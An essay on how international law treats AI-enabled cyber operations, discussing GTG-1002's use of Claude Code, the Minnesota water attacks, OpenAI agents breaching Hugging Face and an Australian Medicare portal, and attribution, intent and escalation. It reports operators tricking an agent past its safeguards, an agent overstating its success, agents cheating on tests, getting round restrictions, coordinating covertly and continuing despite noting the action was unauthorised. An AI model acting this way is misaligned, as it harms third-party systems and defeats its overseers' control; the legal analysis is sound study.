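In November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, reported an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. According to Anthropic, AI did 80 to 90% of the work and people made a few important decisions. It also said that Claude's output sometimes overstated its success, for example by listing passwords that didn't work.

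According to the Lieber Institute's summary, people chose the targets in advance, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators tricked the agent past its safeguards. It then found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords, copied private data and sorted it by intelligence value. It also created backdoors, hidden ways to get back in.

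This operation was espionage, which international law doesn't generally prohibit. Governments disagree about whether such an operation also breaches sovereignty. Under the African Union's position, the unauthorised access would be enough if a state was responsible, while Britain would find no separate breach of sovereignty. Nothing in the published account suggests that the group tried to coerce a government, so the operation was not a prohibited intervention. No one reported destruction or injury, so it was not a use of force or an armed attack either.

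The backdoors are the best reason for doubt, because a group that can get back into a chemical company's network might one day damage the plant. DFAT's version of the test includes consequences that the intruder intended or could reasonably have expected, so proof of planned sabotage would make the campaign more serious. A backdoor alone doesn't prove that sabotage was planned, because spies also use backdoors to return for more files.

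AI's 80 to 90% share of the work does not affect the classification, which would be the same if people had done all of it. The classification does depend on China's alleged role, because without a responsible state the campaign would simply be a crime. Anthropic could see how the group used its model, which is good evidence of the method, but it did not publish the technical traces that outsiders would need to check who was behind the campaign.

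### Minnesota's water systems

On 26 and 27 July 2026, someone interfered with the control equipment of more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026) reports that the plant in Braham went offline. Plymouth lost some communications with its water towers and wastewater pumps and ran them by hand. Maple Plain declared a local emergency but kept its water running.

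Braham has about 1,700 residents. According to NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026), the city asked them to save water while it drew on a backup tank, and workers restored the flow in a couple of hours by taking manual control of the pump. The FBI confirmed similar attacks in at least seven states, and unnamed sources cited in CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* (2026) put the number of states at 12 or more.

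Public evidence doesn't show that the attackers in Minnesota used AI. The idea that they did probably comes from a federal warning on 19 August about attempts to hack Siemens controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that unidentified hackers were using AI-generated scripts disguised as ordinary monitoring tools. But officials had not said which products the Minnesota attackers exploited.

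Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* says "this activity" is likely linked to the water attacks, but the phrase could refer to either the AI-assisted campaign or the earlier Iranian activity mentioned in the previous sentence. Even if the same people were behind both the campaign and the water attacks, they may have started using AI after July, or used it only to prepare for later attacks. Someone who runs an AI-written script also does much more of the work than GTG-1002's operators did.

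The evidence against Iran is stronger, but the US government had not formally accused it when Reuters covered the August warning in *US warns Siemens devices can be hacked*. On 31 July, President Trump said he did not believe Iran was involved and blamed Minnesota instead. Minnesota's IT agency could not yet say whether a single attacker was responsible.

Outside experts were more confident. One told NPR anonymously that intelligence linked the attacks to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and Musheno (2026), in *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems*, called them Iranian outright. In late November, NPR's *The U.S. government is investigating Iranian ties to as many as 50* (2026) reported that cybersecurity experts and US officials believed Iranian hackers were responsible. Iran is therefore the leading suspect, but outsiders can't easily check an anonymous intelligence claim, and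 another attacker could copy a familiar technique.

If Iran was responsible and the two countries had been at peace, disabling pumps would probably have breached American sovereignty, at least for governments that treat sovereignty as a binding rule. Prohibited intervention, which requires coercion, would be harder to establish. Jake Braun, a former White House cyber official, told NPR that Iran wanted to show it could cut off water to military bases and data centres, and to undermine trust in the government. If the aim was to push Washington into ending the war, that might be coercion, but nobody claimed the attacks or made a demand.

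The effects in Minnesota look too small to count as an armed attack. Most places kept their water running, and the known outage in Braham lasted hours. Some governments might call the operation a use of force because it disabled essential infrastructure, but a conventional raid with the same effects would have been very minor.

However, NPR described the attacks as taking place during a war between the United States and Iran. If Iran was responsible, the laws of war already applied, and the more useful legal question is whether the hackers unlawfully attacked civilian objects. Lawyers disagree about that too, because many don't regard a brief loss of function as an "attack" if workers can restore it without replacing parts.

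### A thousand small intrusions

The Minnesota attackers reached more than 30 systems, and a group with AI agents might reach many more. Suppose a state at peace with its neighbour uses AI agents to stop 1,000 of the neighbour's small water plants in the same minute. Each plant serves 1,700 people and takes two hours to repair. The intrusions affect 1.7 million people in total, though each one alone is far below the threshold for an armed attack.

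The harm may also be more than 1,000 times that of one intrusion. If the plants need outside technicians and the country has 100 teams, the first 100 plants reopen after two hours and the last after 20. The average outage is 11 hours, so the country loses 11,000 plant-hours of water treatment. It would have lost only 2,000 if the intrusions had come one at a time, so a lawyer who considered each plant separately would miss most of the damage.

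Lawyers call the idea of adding incidents together the "accumulation of events" or "pinprick" theory. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential but unofficial guide to the law of cyber operations, reports that most of its experts would combine small incidents if the incidents were related, the same party or several acting together carried them out, and their total effects were grave enough. NATO's leaders said in 2021 that significant malicious cyber activities might together amount to an armed attack in certain circumstances.

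The International Court of Justice has left open whether a series of smaller incidents can together amount to an armed attack, but it has never accepted a claim on that basis. In the Nicaragua case it lacked the information to decide whether certain border raids amounted "singly or collectively" to an armed attack. In 2003 it found that a series of incidents in the Persian Gulf, even taken together, did not justify American strikes on Iranian oil platforms. In 2005 it said that even if a series of raids into Uganda could be counted together, Congo was not responsible for them.

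| Version of the 1,000 intrusions | Would lawyers add them together? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| One state stops every plant, and all reopen within a day | Probably | A serious breach, perhaps force, but a weak case for armed attack |
| One state stops every plant for two weeks, and hundreds of people die | Yes | A strong case for armed attack |
| One state copies files from every plant and disables nothing | Perhaps, but there is no damage to add | Espionage, and a breach of sovereignty for some governments |
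| Forty unrelated groups use the same free program | No | Many separate incidents, most of them probably crimes |

The spread of ARTEX shows that the last case is realistic. If investigators can tie only 600 of the intrusions to one state, only those 600 count towards that state's total.

The main objection to accumulation is that it makes war easier to justify. A government could save up minor grievances for years and then present them as one large attack when it wanted to use force. There is no agreed limit on how far back it may go, and it is unclear whether a proportionate response should match the most recent incident or the whole series.

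These objections are much weaker for intrusions that happen in the same minute on the same order. A raid by 100 bombers counts as one attack, and a single command to 1,000 agents looks much more like that raid than like years of border clashes. Lawyers may need accumulation only if the intrusions come in separate waves or under separate orders.

### When the response is automated

Agents that can disable 1,000 plants in a minute give the defender a reason to automate as well. But even after an armed attack, a state may use force only when necessary and proportionate. Roscini explains that force is necessary when no alternative is reasonably available. Proportionality depends on whether the methods and effects of the response are justifiable for the purpose of defence, so the response doesn't have to match the damage the defender suffered.

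He doubts that engineers could write such judgements into code, because they are abstract and depend heavily on context. He thinks AI may help identify an incoming attack, but that using it to decide whether force is necessary and proportionate would bring as many challenges as advantages.

Margulies is more favourable to automation. He argues that seconds can decide how much damage an intrusion does, and that an overly strict rule on proportionality would reward the state that attacks first. He would give the victim a "margin of appreciation", or some leeway for effects beyond strict proportionality, if it took feasible precautions. These are mapping the opponent's networks beforehand, having other systems monitor the agent that responds, helping to repair needless damage, and regularly reviewing how its agents perform. Margulies acknowledges that the law on self-defence is only moving towards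 requiring such precautions, but he thinks they already have value as evidence that a state took care.

His first precaution, mapping an opponent's networks in peacetime, usually means breaking into them. Some governments consider such intrusions unlawful, and others could mistake them for preparation to attack.

Speed also matters most for measures that don't involve force. Software can disconnect a pump, block an address or cancel a stolen password within the defender's own network, and none of this requires a right of self-defence. In Braham, workers solved the immediate problem by switching to manual control. If a state can stop the harm at home, it will struggle to show that its software had to destroy a computer abroad within seconds.

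That computer may not belong to the attacker. In another of DFAT's examples, one state routes an operation through servers in a second state, without that state's knowledge, to harm a third. The third state is not allowed to take countermeasures against the second. A program that automatically disabled the server sending the malicious traffic would therefore hit the wrong country, and perhaps a hospital that shared the server. Israel's Iron Dome, which Roscini mentions as a partly autonomous defence already in use, doesn't have this problem because it targets the incoming rocket itself.

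Software also can't easily determine whether an armed response would come too late to be lawful. Roscini writes that if an attack has ended and the victim can't reasonably foresee another, a late armed response is an unlawful reprisal. If the attack belonged to a wider campaign, the victim may act to prevent the next one. A two-minute intrusion could be an isolated attack or part of a campaign, and the evidence that distinguishes them may be an intercepted order or a diplomatic message that the defending software never receives.

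Some lawyers would also allow force against an attack that is imminent but hasn't begun. If this is allowed, Roscini would require the attack to be unavoidable and so close that the victim has no time for alternatives. An agent hidden in a power grid might be able to cut the electricity within seconds of an order, but the order may never come. The agent's speed alone doesn't make an attack imminent, and a defender who has found it can often remove it instead of using force.

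## Who is the attacker when software acts beyond its orders?

Victims of a break-in usually struggle to find out who was behind it. In several cases in 2026, the source was easy to identify because the companies whose AI agents had broken in admitted it, but nobody at those companies had ordered the break-ins. International law has rules for deciding when a state is responsible for someone else's act. These rules work fairly well for a soldier who disobeys orders, but they are harder to apply to a company's software. Lawyers also disagree about whether a state can breach the ban on force unintentionally.

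### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), each agent had to attack a practice program and retrieve a hidden answer. The company ran these tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It had authorised the agents to attack the practice programs, but not to pool their work across separate tasks, roam the internet or attack anyone else's systems.

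OpenAI's agents exploited weaknesses in its shared systems to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. On 10 July an agent found publicly exposed login details for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over the following days, agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

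METR, an organisation that tests AI models, analysed the attack with another group, Redwood Research. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the two groups to examine only 7 to 13 July. Their analysis leaves out the weeks when the agents first got round the restrictions, and the days after 13 July when agents took over part of OpenAI's own research network.

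The agents were mostly trying to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. Most agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but they carried on because they had read that the test also checked how an agent found the answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

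Some of the agents identified the problem in their recorded reasoning. One described the attack as "potentially outside intended scope" and "arguably unauthorized", then cited the goal as a reason to continue. A court would probably treat a similar note by a human hacker as good evidence of guilt. It is much less clear whose guilt an agent's note could prove, since nobody at OpenAI had read it at the time.

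In late May, however, an internal team at OpenAI had already noticed an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission, but the staff who handled a related security incident in July did not know how much the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. This matters because some legal tests depend on what the deployer of a system should have expected.

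Anthropic made similar disclosures. On 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency, the company said that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests dating back to April. A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

A misconfigured test makes it harder to say what the agent was authorized to do. If the settings wrongly presented a real company as part of the exercise, the agent may have followed its instructions even though the testers never meant it to attack that company. The OpenAI agents had to get round technical barriers, so it is much clearer that they exceeded their task.

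### The Medicare statistics portal

The Australian case began with a more ordinary task, researching public spending on medicine. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent doing this research visited a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that after the site blocked its access to certain information, the agent found a way round. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the agent had chosen to "scale the fence".

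The agent reached public and non-public files. OpenAI said these included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. The agent's models had been looking up answers to questions about Australia, and OpenAI said they "took actions we did not intend", so the break-in went beyond the authorised research.

OpenAI learned of the intrusion only in August and told the Australian government in September, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a law requiring companies to report such breaches. They acknowledged that reporting was still voluntary.

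Australian officials chose their words carefully and, in the statements quoted here, did not accuse the United States of anything. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, called the incident "obviously unacceptable", while Marles called the access "unauthorised" and its impact "relatively minor". PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, the prime minister's department document that set up an official review, refers in its title to "an AI-driven cyber incident". Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes a press release in which the government said that "a rogue AI agent" had "infiltrated government websites".

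"Rogue" is a slightly odd word for the government to use, because it suggests that the owner was no longer responsible for the agent once it lost control of it. The government is considering making developers responsible in such cases. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that ministers accepted 18 recommendations in November, including one to consider a new offence of "failure to prevent". A company would commit this offence if it developed a model that caused harm and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The prosecutor would not have to show that anyone at the company wanted the model to break in.

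Accounts differ on whether the agent's access was illegal under current law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no law, but Arab48, a news site, relays an Associated Press report that this was unclear. The Australian police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so the lack of a prosecution is weak evidence that the access was lawful.

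### Was the United States responsible?

OpenAI is an American company, so Australia could at least ask whether the United States had broken international law. Lawyers would start with the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments rely heavily on them. Under them, a state is responsible only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

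A state is always responsible for its own organs, such as its army, ministries and courts. OpenAI is a private company and not an organ under American law. The International Court of Justice would treat a private group as a state organ only if the group depended completely on the state. OpenAI sells software to the government, but it has its own investors, managers and customers, so it is far from completely dependent.

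A state is also responsible for the acts of a private body that exercises governmental authority under its law. The usual example is a security company that runs a prison. If the United States had empowered OpenAI to collect foreign intelligence, it might be responsible for intrusions by OpenAI's agents. But any student could look up what Australia spends on medicine, and no public evidence suggests that OpenAI was using official powers to do so.

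The third possibility is that the United States instructed, directed or controlled the operation. In the Nicaragua case, the Court held that backing the Contra rebels did not make the United States responsible for all their violations of the laws of war. To be responsible, it would have needed "effective control" of the operations in which the violations happened. Nothing suggests that an American official knew about OpenAI's research task, let alone controlled it. Adopting the intrusion as its own afterwards could also have made the United States responsible, but it did not do so.

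The answer would be less obvious if a US government department had hired OpenAI to do the research. According to the Commission's commentary, a state that gives lawful instructions to a private contractor does not generally accept the risk that the contractor will carry them out unlawfully. The government could say that it had ordered only a report on medicine spending. But if it effectively controlled the operation, it would be responsible even if the contractor had ignored a particular instruction. A state that wanted to benefit from unpredictable agents without being blamed for their actions would therefore have some reason to hire a company and avoid supervising it closely.

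Even when a private act is not attributable to a state, the state may have breached a duty of its own. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice found that Albania must have known about mines in its waters and should have warned approaching ships. It held that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate another state's rights. Lawyers call the resulting duty "due diligence".

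States disagree on whether this duty applies to cyber operations. The Netherlands accepts that it does, while Israel has doubted that state practice supports a binding rule. The *Tallinn Manual* applies it only to operations with serious consequences for another state, and most of its experts saw no general duty to monitor networks in advance.

The United States has a good defence under any of these views. The agent entered the portal on 18 June, and OpenAI itself didn't find out until August. There is no sign that the American government knew in time to stop anything. The Australian government also considered the harm minor.

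A better precedent for Australia might be the Trail Smelter arbitration, which ended in 1941. Fumes from a private smelter in Canada had damaged farms in the United States, and the tribunal held Canada responsible. But the smelter had been polluting the same valley for years, so Canada knew exactly what was happening and where. The American government now knows only in general that agents from its companies sometimes break into other people's systems, not that a particular agent is about to enter a particular foreign website.

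A reporting law could narrow this difference. If American companies had to report every serious loss of control to their government within a few days, the government would learn more about operations that were still under way or likely to happen again. Other states could then reasonably expect it to do more.

On the public evidence, Australia therefore has no claim against the United States, so it cannot take countermeasures. It can still regulate OpenAI, sue it or prosecute it. Australia could hardly plead necessity over some statistics and file names, but it might in a much worse case. Necessity can excuse an otherwise unlawful act if that act is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. Unlike countermeasures, it doesn't require wrongdoing by another state, so it would be available against an agent that no state had sent.

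### If an army had sent the agent

If a foreign army had deployed the same agent with the same research task, attribution would be simple. The armed forces are a state organ, and a state is legally responsible for what its organs do, even when they exceed their authority. *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* (Buchan, 2026) applies this rule to armed forces and intelligence agencies that deploy AI.

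Many lawyers would say that an agent's overreach poses no special problem, because AI is a tool and the attacker is the state that launched it. This position fits well with Katie Johnston's view that AI is only a means of deciding to use force, and with Tim McFarland's account of autonomy as control that an operator exercises in advance. When a torpedo turns the wrong way and hits a ship, no one asks whether the torpedo or the navy attacked it, and on this view the same is true when an agent picks the wrong server.

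An army is responsible for a disobedient soldier's acts as well as for a faulty torpedo, so attribution doesn't depend on which of the two an AI agent resembles more. An agent could be seen as closer to the soldier, since it chooses its own steps and may even record that a step is unauthorised. The tool view is right that armies need no new attribution rule here. It is less useful for private contractors, because the state is not always responsible when they exceed their instructions, and it doesn't settle whether an act attributable to the army was unlawful.

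The Medicare intrusion would not have been a use of force even if an army's agent had carried it out, because the agent copied some files and broke nothing. The legal dispute would be about espionage and sovereignty, on which governments disagree.

Suppose the army's agent, after the portal refused it, entered a connected hospital network and shut down the machines there, and 12 patients died. The commander would have used force by ordering this, but had ordered only a report on medicine spending and presumably did not intend any harm.

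### Must force be intentional?

Most specialists think a state breaches the ban on force only if it meant to use force, but they can mean several things by this. "Specific intent" requires that the state meant to hit the target it hit. "Hostile intent" requires that it meant to use force against the particular country it hit. "General intent" requires only that it meant to use force against someone. Buchan, a professor of international law at the University of Reading, writes that most of those who discuss the question prefer hostile intent, but he disagrees.

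| Standard | A drone destroys the wrong building in the target country | A drone crosses the border and hits a third country | Spying software shuts down a hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific intent | No breach | No breach | No breach |
| Hostile intent | Breach | No breach | No breach |
| General intent | Breach | Breach | No breach |
| Reasonable care | Breach if the state was careless | Breach if the state was careless | Breach if the state was careless |
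| Buchan's test | Breach if the harm was foreseeable | Breach if the harm was foreseeable | Breach if the harm was foreseeable |

The last column is the closest match for an agent that exceeds its task. The state is not responsible under any of the three kinds of intent, because it planned no violence.

Supporters of an intent requirement rely partly on the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, which renounced war "as an instrument of national policy", because states adopt policies deliberately. They also point out that a threat of force has to be intentional, and that the United Nations Charter bans threats and uses of force in the same sentence. Buchan replies that the Charter's ban is wider than the Pact's, and that two prohibitions in the same sentence can have different conditions. These replies seem right, but they only show that the rule might not require intent.

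State practice should matter more, but the main example is ambiguous. In May 1999, during NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the pilots had the wrong location for a Yugoslav target. Supporters of requiring hostile intent note that China protested on grounds of sovereignty and diplomatic law and did not expressly invoke the ban on force. Buchan notes that China also demanded that NATO take responsibility "[w]hether deliberate or not", and that Russia and Iraq both said the bombing violated the UN Charter.

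China's phrase suggests that a mistake was no excuse, but it may have meant only that a mistake didn't excuse violating the protection of embassies, which is a different obligation. One angry Security Council debate a day or so after the bombing is weak evidence for either side.

Buchan's better and more recent evidence comes from the statements many governments have published on how the ban on force applies to cyber operations. He finds none that makes intention or negligence a condition. Australia and New Zealand refer to effects that the state "intended or reasonably expected", and the African Union refers to effects that were "expected". If it is enough that an effect was expected, the state need not have intended it.

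That is a fair reading, though not the only one. These passages mostly explain how to measure the gravity of a cyber operation, so they may not have been written with mistakes in mind. In 2012 the United States listed intent as one of several factors, which Buchan reads as making it relevant but not essential. It would be easier to tell what governments think if one of them had suffered a lethal accident caused by a foreign army's agent.

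He also argues that if the law required intent, victims could rarely prove their case, because they can see a destroyed hospital but not what another government intended. A state could then deploy a badly tested agent, call every disaster a malfunction and keep the evidence in its own files.

### What a reasonable state would expect

Buchan would hold a state responsible for an accident only if the state was both a factual and a legal cause of it. A state is a factual cause if the harm would not have happened but for its conduct, and a legal cause if the link between that conduct and the harm is close enough for responsibility to be fair.

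The first part, the "but for" test, is usually easy to apply. If the army hadn't deployed the agent, the hospital would have kept running. But the test can fail when several causes were each enough to produce the harm. If five states independently disabled the same network at the same moment, each could say that the network would have failed anyway. Buchan accepts this result, although some legal scholars have proposed other tests to avoid it.

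Courts have used several standards for the second part, the link between the operation and the harm. Norway's statement on cyber operations refers to the "directness" of the link. The American standard is whether the operation "proximately" resulted in the harm. Buchan finds directness too narrow for software because its effects can spread through several networks, and he finds proximity too vague. He prefers to ask whether a reasonable state in the same position would have expected the harm.

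He illustrates this with a surveillance drone that crashes abroad in a storm. The state is responsible if the storm was forecast, but not if the weather was exceptionally bad. The same reasoning applies when outsiders tamper with a system. A state that knows its drone is easy to jam is responsible if someone jams it and it crashes, but it may not be responsible if the attack was unprecedented and highly sophisticated.

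Buchan considered software that a state sends to copy data, but that decides by itself to delete the data or shut down the network. He doubted that the technology was advanced enough for this, but argued that a state shouldn't deploy such software unless it was reasonably confident about what the software would do. The incidents of 2026 have made his doubt out of date. The Hugging Face agents developed attacks that nobody had assigned to them, although they didn't set out to destroy anything. The publicity makes it hard for any government to claim that it never imagined such a thing.

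Responsibility still depends largely on how precisely the state has to foresee the harm. After July 2026 a reasonable army would expect that a capable agent might enter a system without permission, but it might not expect the agent to switch off a hospital. If foreseeing "some unauthorised access" is enough, the army is responsible for the 12 deaths. If it has to foresee harm of roughly that kind, its responsibility depends on whether its agents had ever damaged a system in testing and whether it knew the portal shared a network with a hospital. Buchan would hold an army responsible for almost everything that followed if it could not predict its agent's behaviour.

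The number of agents also matters. Suppose an army runs 1,000 tests, and its agent does something destructive and unauthorised in two of them. A single deployment then has a 0.2% chance of such an incident, which a reasonable officer might well accept. If the army deploys 5,000 agents at the same rate, it should expect about ten incidents. If the incidents are independent, the chance of at least one is over 99.9%.

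At that scale, even the intent requirement might not protect the army. Buchan notes that lawyers can infer hostile intent when a state is virtually certain that its operation will have forcible effects, even if it doesn't want them. An army that sent all 5,000 agents into one country's networks after seeing those test results would struggle to call the outcome an accident. The dispute between intention and foreseeability matters most for small deployments and for failures that didn't appear in testing.

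### The case for reasonable care

A standard of reasonable care would fall between these positions. Under it, a state would breach the ban on force if it failed to take the precautions a careful state would have taken, even if it meant no harm. A state that took those precautions would not be in breach, even if the accident was foreseeable.

Traces of this standard appear in past disputes. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after mistaking it for a fighter, killing all 290 people aboard. Iran maintained that the attack was deliberate, but added that even a mistake would have involved gross negligence and recklessness. Nigeria argued in another case that its troops had been on a disputed peninsula because of an "honest belief" or "reasonable mistake" about the border. The International Court of Justice decided in 2002 that the peninsula belonged to Cameroon,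 but did not say whether a reasonable mistake would have been an excuse.

The best argument for this standard is that accusing a state of breaching the ban on force is very serious. A government that tested its agent for months, kept it off sensitive networks and had people ready to stop it has not behaved like an aggressor. If the law treats that government and an aggressor the same, the accusation may carry less weight, and an apology and compensation become harder to offer because they look like a confession. The standard would also give states a reason to take precautions.

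A standard of care and Buchan's test differ most clearly in a case like Stuxnet. Suppose a state puts a program into a sealed nuclear plant and takes every reasonable step to keep it there, but a technician accidentally carries it out and it damages factories in other countries. The state is probably not responsible under a standard of care, but Buchan would hold it responsible because anyone who builds a secret virus can foresee that it may escape.

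His result seems better in that example, because the state chose to run the risk for its own benefit and the factories' owners had no say in it. In many other examples, though, the two standards give the same answer. Buchan repeatedly asks how well the state trained and tested its system, as a lawyer who believed in reasonable care could also do. For instance, he writes that if a well-tested system met industry standards and had resisted similar attacks before, an attack that tricks it is unforeseeable.

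Under both standards, victims would also struggle to get the evidence they need. A patient's death is enough to show harm, but only the army has the test results that show what it should have expected. OpenAI published much of what its agents had done and let outsiders examine a week of it. An army would be much less likely to do so. A court could partly solve this by presuming that the harm was foreseeable unless the state produced its records, which would give states a good reason to keep them.

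Under either standard, an innocent explanation would not necessarily clear the state. It helps governments to know this before a crisis, because a government may think it is denying responsibility by admitting to a mistake when the victim takes that admission as a confession.

### Can software be a party to a conflict?

So far, the attacker has been a state or a company. But nobody ordered the agents that broke into Hugging Face to do so, and they coordinated in large numbers. It might therefore seem natural to treat the agents themselves as the attacker.

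Under the laws of war, a party to a conflict is either a state or an organised armed group. An army's software agents would be among its weapons and methods, so the state would be the party. Agents that belonged to rebels would likewise count as the rebels' weapons. Software could be a party in its own right only if the agents together formed an organised armed group.

The Yugoslavia tribunal's 1995 decision also set out the usual test for civil wars, which requires protracted armed violence between a government and organised armed groups, or between such groups. In later cases, judges assessed organisation by evidence such as a command structure, internal discipline and the ability to plan operations and speak with one voice. They assessed intensity by the number and length of the clashes, the weapons used, the deaths and the destruction.

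The agents do surprisingly well on parts of the organisation test. They divided the work, with some searching for login details while others developed attacks. One agent told the rest to hold off while it prepared to copy some data, and others waited for its permission. Some called themselves a "swarm" or "collective". The *Tallinn Manual* accepts that a group whose members meet only online can be organised if it has leaders who coordinate its activities, for instance by allocating targets and sharing tools.

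But the coordination was patchy. OpenAI reports that agents got in each other's way and that some ignored requests to pause. An agent could issue an instruction that others followed for a while, but no command structure lasted from one operation to the next. Nobody could discipline an agent that disobeyed, and the agents had no way to make the group follow the laws of war, for example by sparing hospitals. Each agent existed to complete a test, and OpenAI could shut it down by stopping the test.

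The intrusion into Hugging Face clearly fails the intensity test. It lasted a few days, killed nobody and caused no reported physical damage. Neither side was a government or an armed group, and the company dealt with it as a security incident, without calling in troops. Seven thousand agents doing the same thing would have failed the test just as clearly, because the legal criteria are how the participants are organised and how much violence there is, not how many take part.

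A harder case would be a well-organised swarm of software agents that escaped its developer, ran for months on stolen computers and repeatedly caused deaths. Most lawyers would still hesitate to call it an armed group, because the rules for parties to a conflict assume that people are involved. The rules require a party to treat prisoners humanely and allow courts to punish commanders who don't, but a court couldn't usefully put a software agent on trial.

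Treating the swarm as a party would also achieve little. A government doesn't need the laws of war to delete hostile software from its own networks. If the software is running on computers abroad, the government has to deal with the state where the computers are, and calling the swarm an armed group wouldn't give it that state's consent. The label might do harm if officials treated the owners of infected computers as supporters of an enemy.

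One person with many agents could be harder to classify under the existing tests than agents with no person behind them. The organisation test is based on the assumption that a campaign of serious violence takes many people, which was nearly always true. Suppose one man uses 700 agents to attack his own country's hospitals and power stations for six months, and hundreds of people die. The violence might be intense enough for a civil war, but one man isn't an organised group. Unless he was working with others or for a state, the police would have to deal with him as a criminal.

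## Can escalation by software be deliberate, inadvertent or accidental?

A government that has traced an intrusion to another state still has to work out whether that state meant to make the conflict worse. The answer affects its response, because a threat may restrain a rival who is escalating on purpose but can't undo a mistake. All the usual types of escalation depend on what some person intended or knew, so they still apply when software takes the action, but the victim mostly sees only what the software did.

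### Five types of escalation

Forrest Morgan and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, defined three types in *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study for the US Air Force.

Escalation is deliberate when a party crosses a threshold more or less on purpose, knowing this could escalate the conflict. Germany did this in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare, hoping to strangle Britain's economy.

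Escalation is inadvertent when a party means to act but doesn't realise that the other side will see the act as crossing a threshold. When United Nations forces advanced into North Korea in 1950, Washington failed to see that China was likely to intervene. Morgan and colleagues cite later research in Chinese records which suggests that China's threshold was the 38th parallel, the line between North and South, rather than the approach to the Chinese border, as historians had long thought. The forces crossed the parallel long before they neared the border.

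Escalation is accidental when nobody in charge intended the event that caused it. On 24 August 1940, German bombers hit London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin the next night, which contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz.

Morgan and colleagues also count escalation as accidental when troops act on purpose but against their leaders' intent, because they either misunderstood or ignored their orders. Writers on nuclear weapons often treat this separately as unauthorised use. The distinction is worth keeping because a soldier who opens fire against orders has made a choice, whereas nobody chose to bomb the wrong city in 1940.

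In catalytic escalation, a third party sets two others against each other. Malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained false traces of North Korean hackers, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. The false traces were attempted catalytic escalation if Russia wanted the two Koreas to clash, but ordinary concealment if it only wanted to avoid blame. An AI agent that strayed into one state's network through another state's servers might also cause a quarrel between the two states, but this wouldn't be catalytic escalation unless a person had wanted the quarrel.

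| Type | What a person intended or knew | What can help prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | A leader chose the act and knew it could escalate | Threats, stronger defences, rewards for restraint |
| Inadvertent | A leader chose the act but didn't see that it crossed a threshold | Explaining where the thresholds are |
| Accidental | No leader chose the act | Testing, training, more reliable equipment |
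| Unauthorised | A subordinate chose the act against the leaders' wishes | Clear orders, technical locks, discipline |
| Catalytic | A third party wanted two others to fight | Careful attribution, contact between the two |

One crisis can involve several of these types. The bombing of London was accidental, but the British government chose to bomb Berlin.

### One agent on three missions

Suppose a state's cyber command has an AI agent that can break into networks, and a rival state guards its coast with radars.

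If the commander orders the agent to switch off the rival's radars before a naval blockade, the escalation is deliberate. The agent may choose which servers to attack and in what order, but the commander wants the radars off and knows the rival will see this as escalation.

Suppose a commander only wants to know how many of a rival's radars work, and orders a software agent to probe the rival's network. The agent maps the network and copies a few files. The rival finds the agent, assumes an attack is coming and sends its fleet to sea. This is inadvertent escalation, because the agent did as the commander asked, but the commander misjudged how the rival would interpret the probe.

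AI could make that mistake more common. A human team that examines six systems a week may look like spies, but an AI agent with the same order that examines 400 in one night may look like the first stage of an attack. Armed forces have caused similar misunderstandings without AI. According to Morgan and colleagues, during the war in Bosnia NATO extended its attacks on air defences from the east of the country to the west once it had enough aircraft. NATO considered this routine, but the Serbs saw it as a deliberate and significant escalation.

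In one example of an out-of-scope intrusion, a commander tells an AI agent to map a shipping company's network. The agent finds a password there that also opens the radar network. It enters that network and changes a setting to keep its access, and the radars stop working. The commander neither ordered nor expected this.

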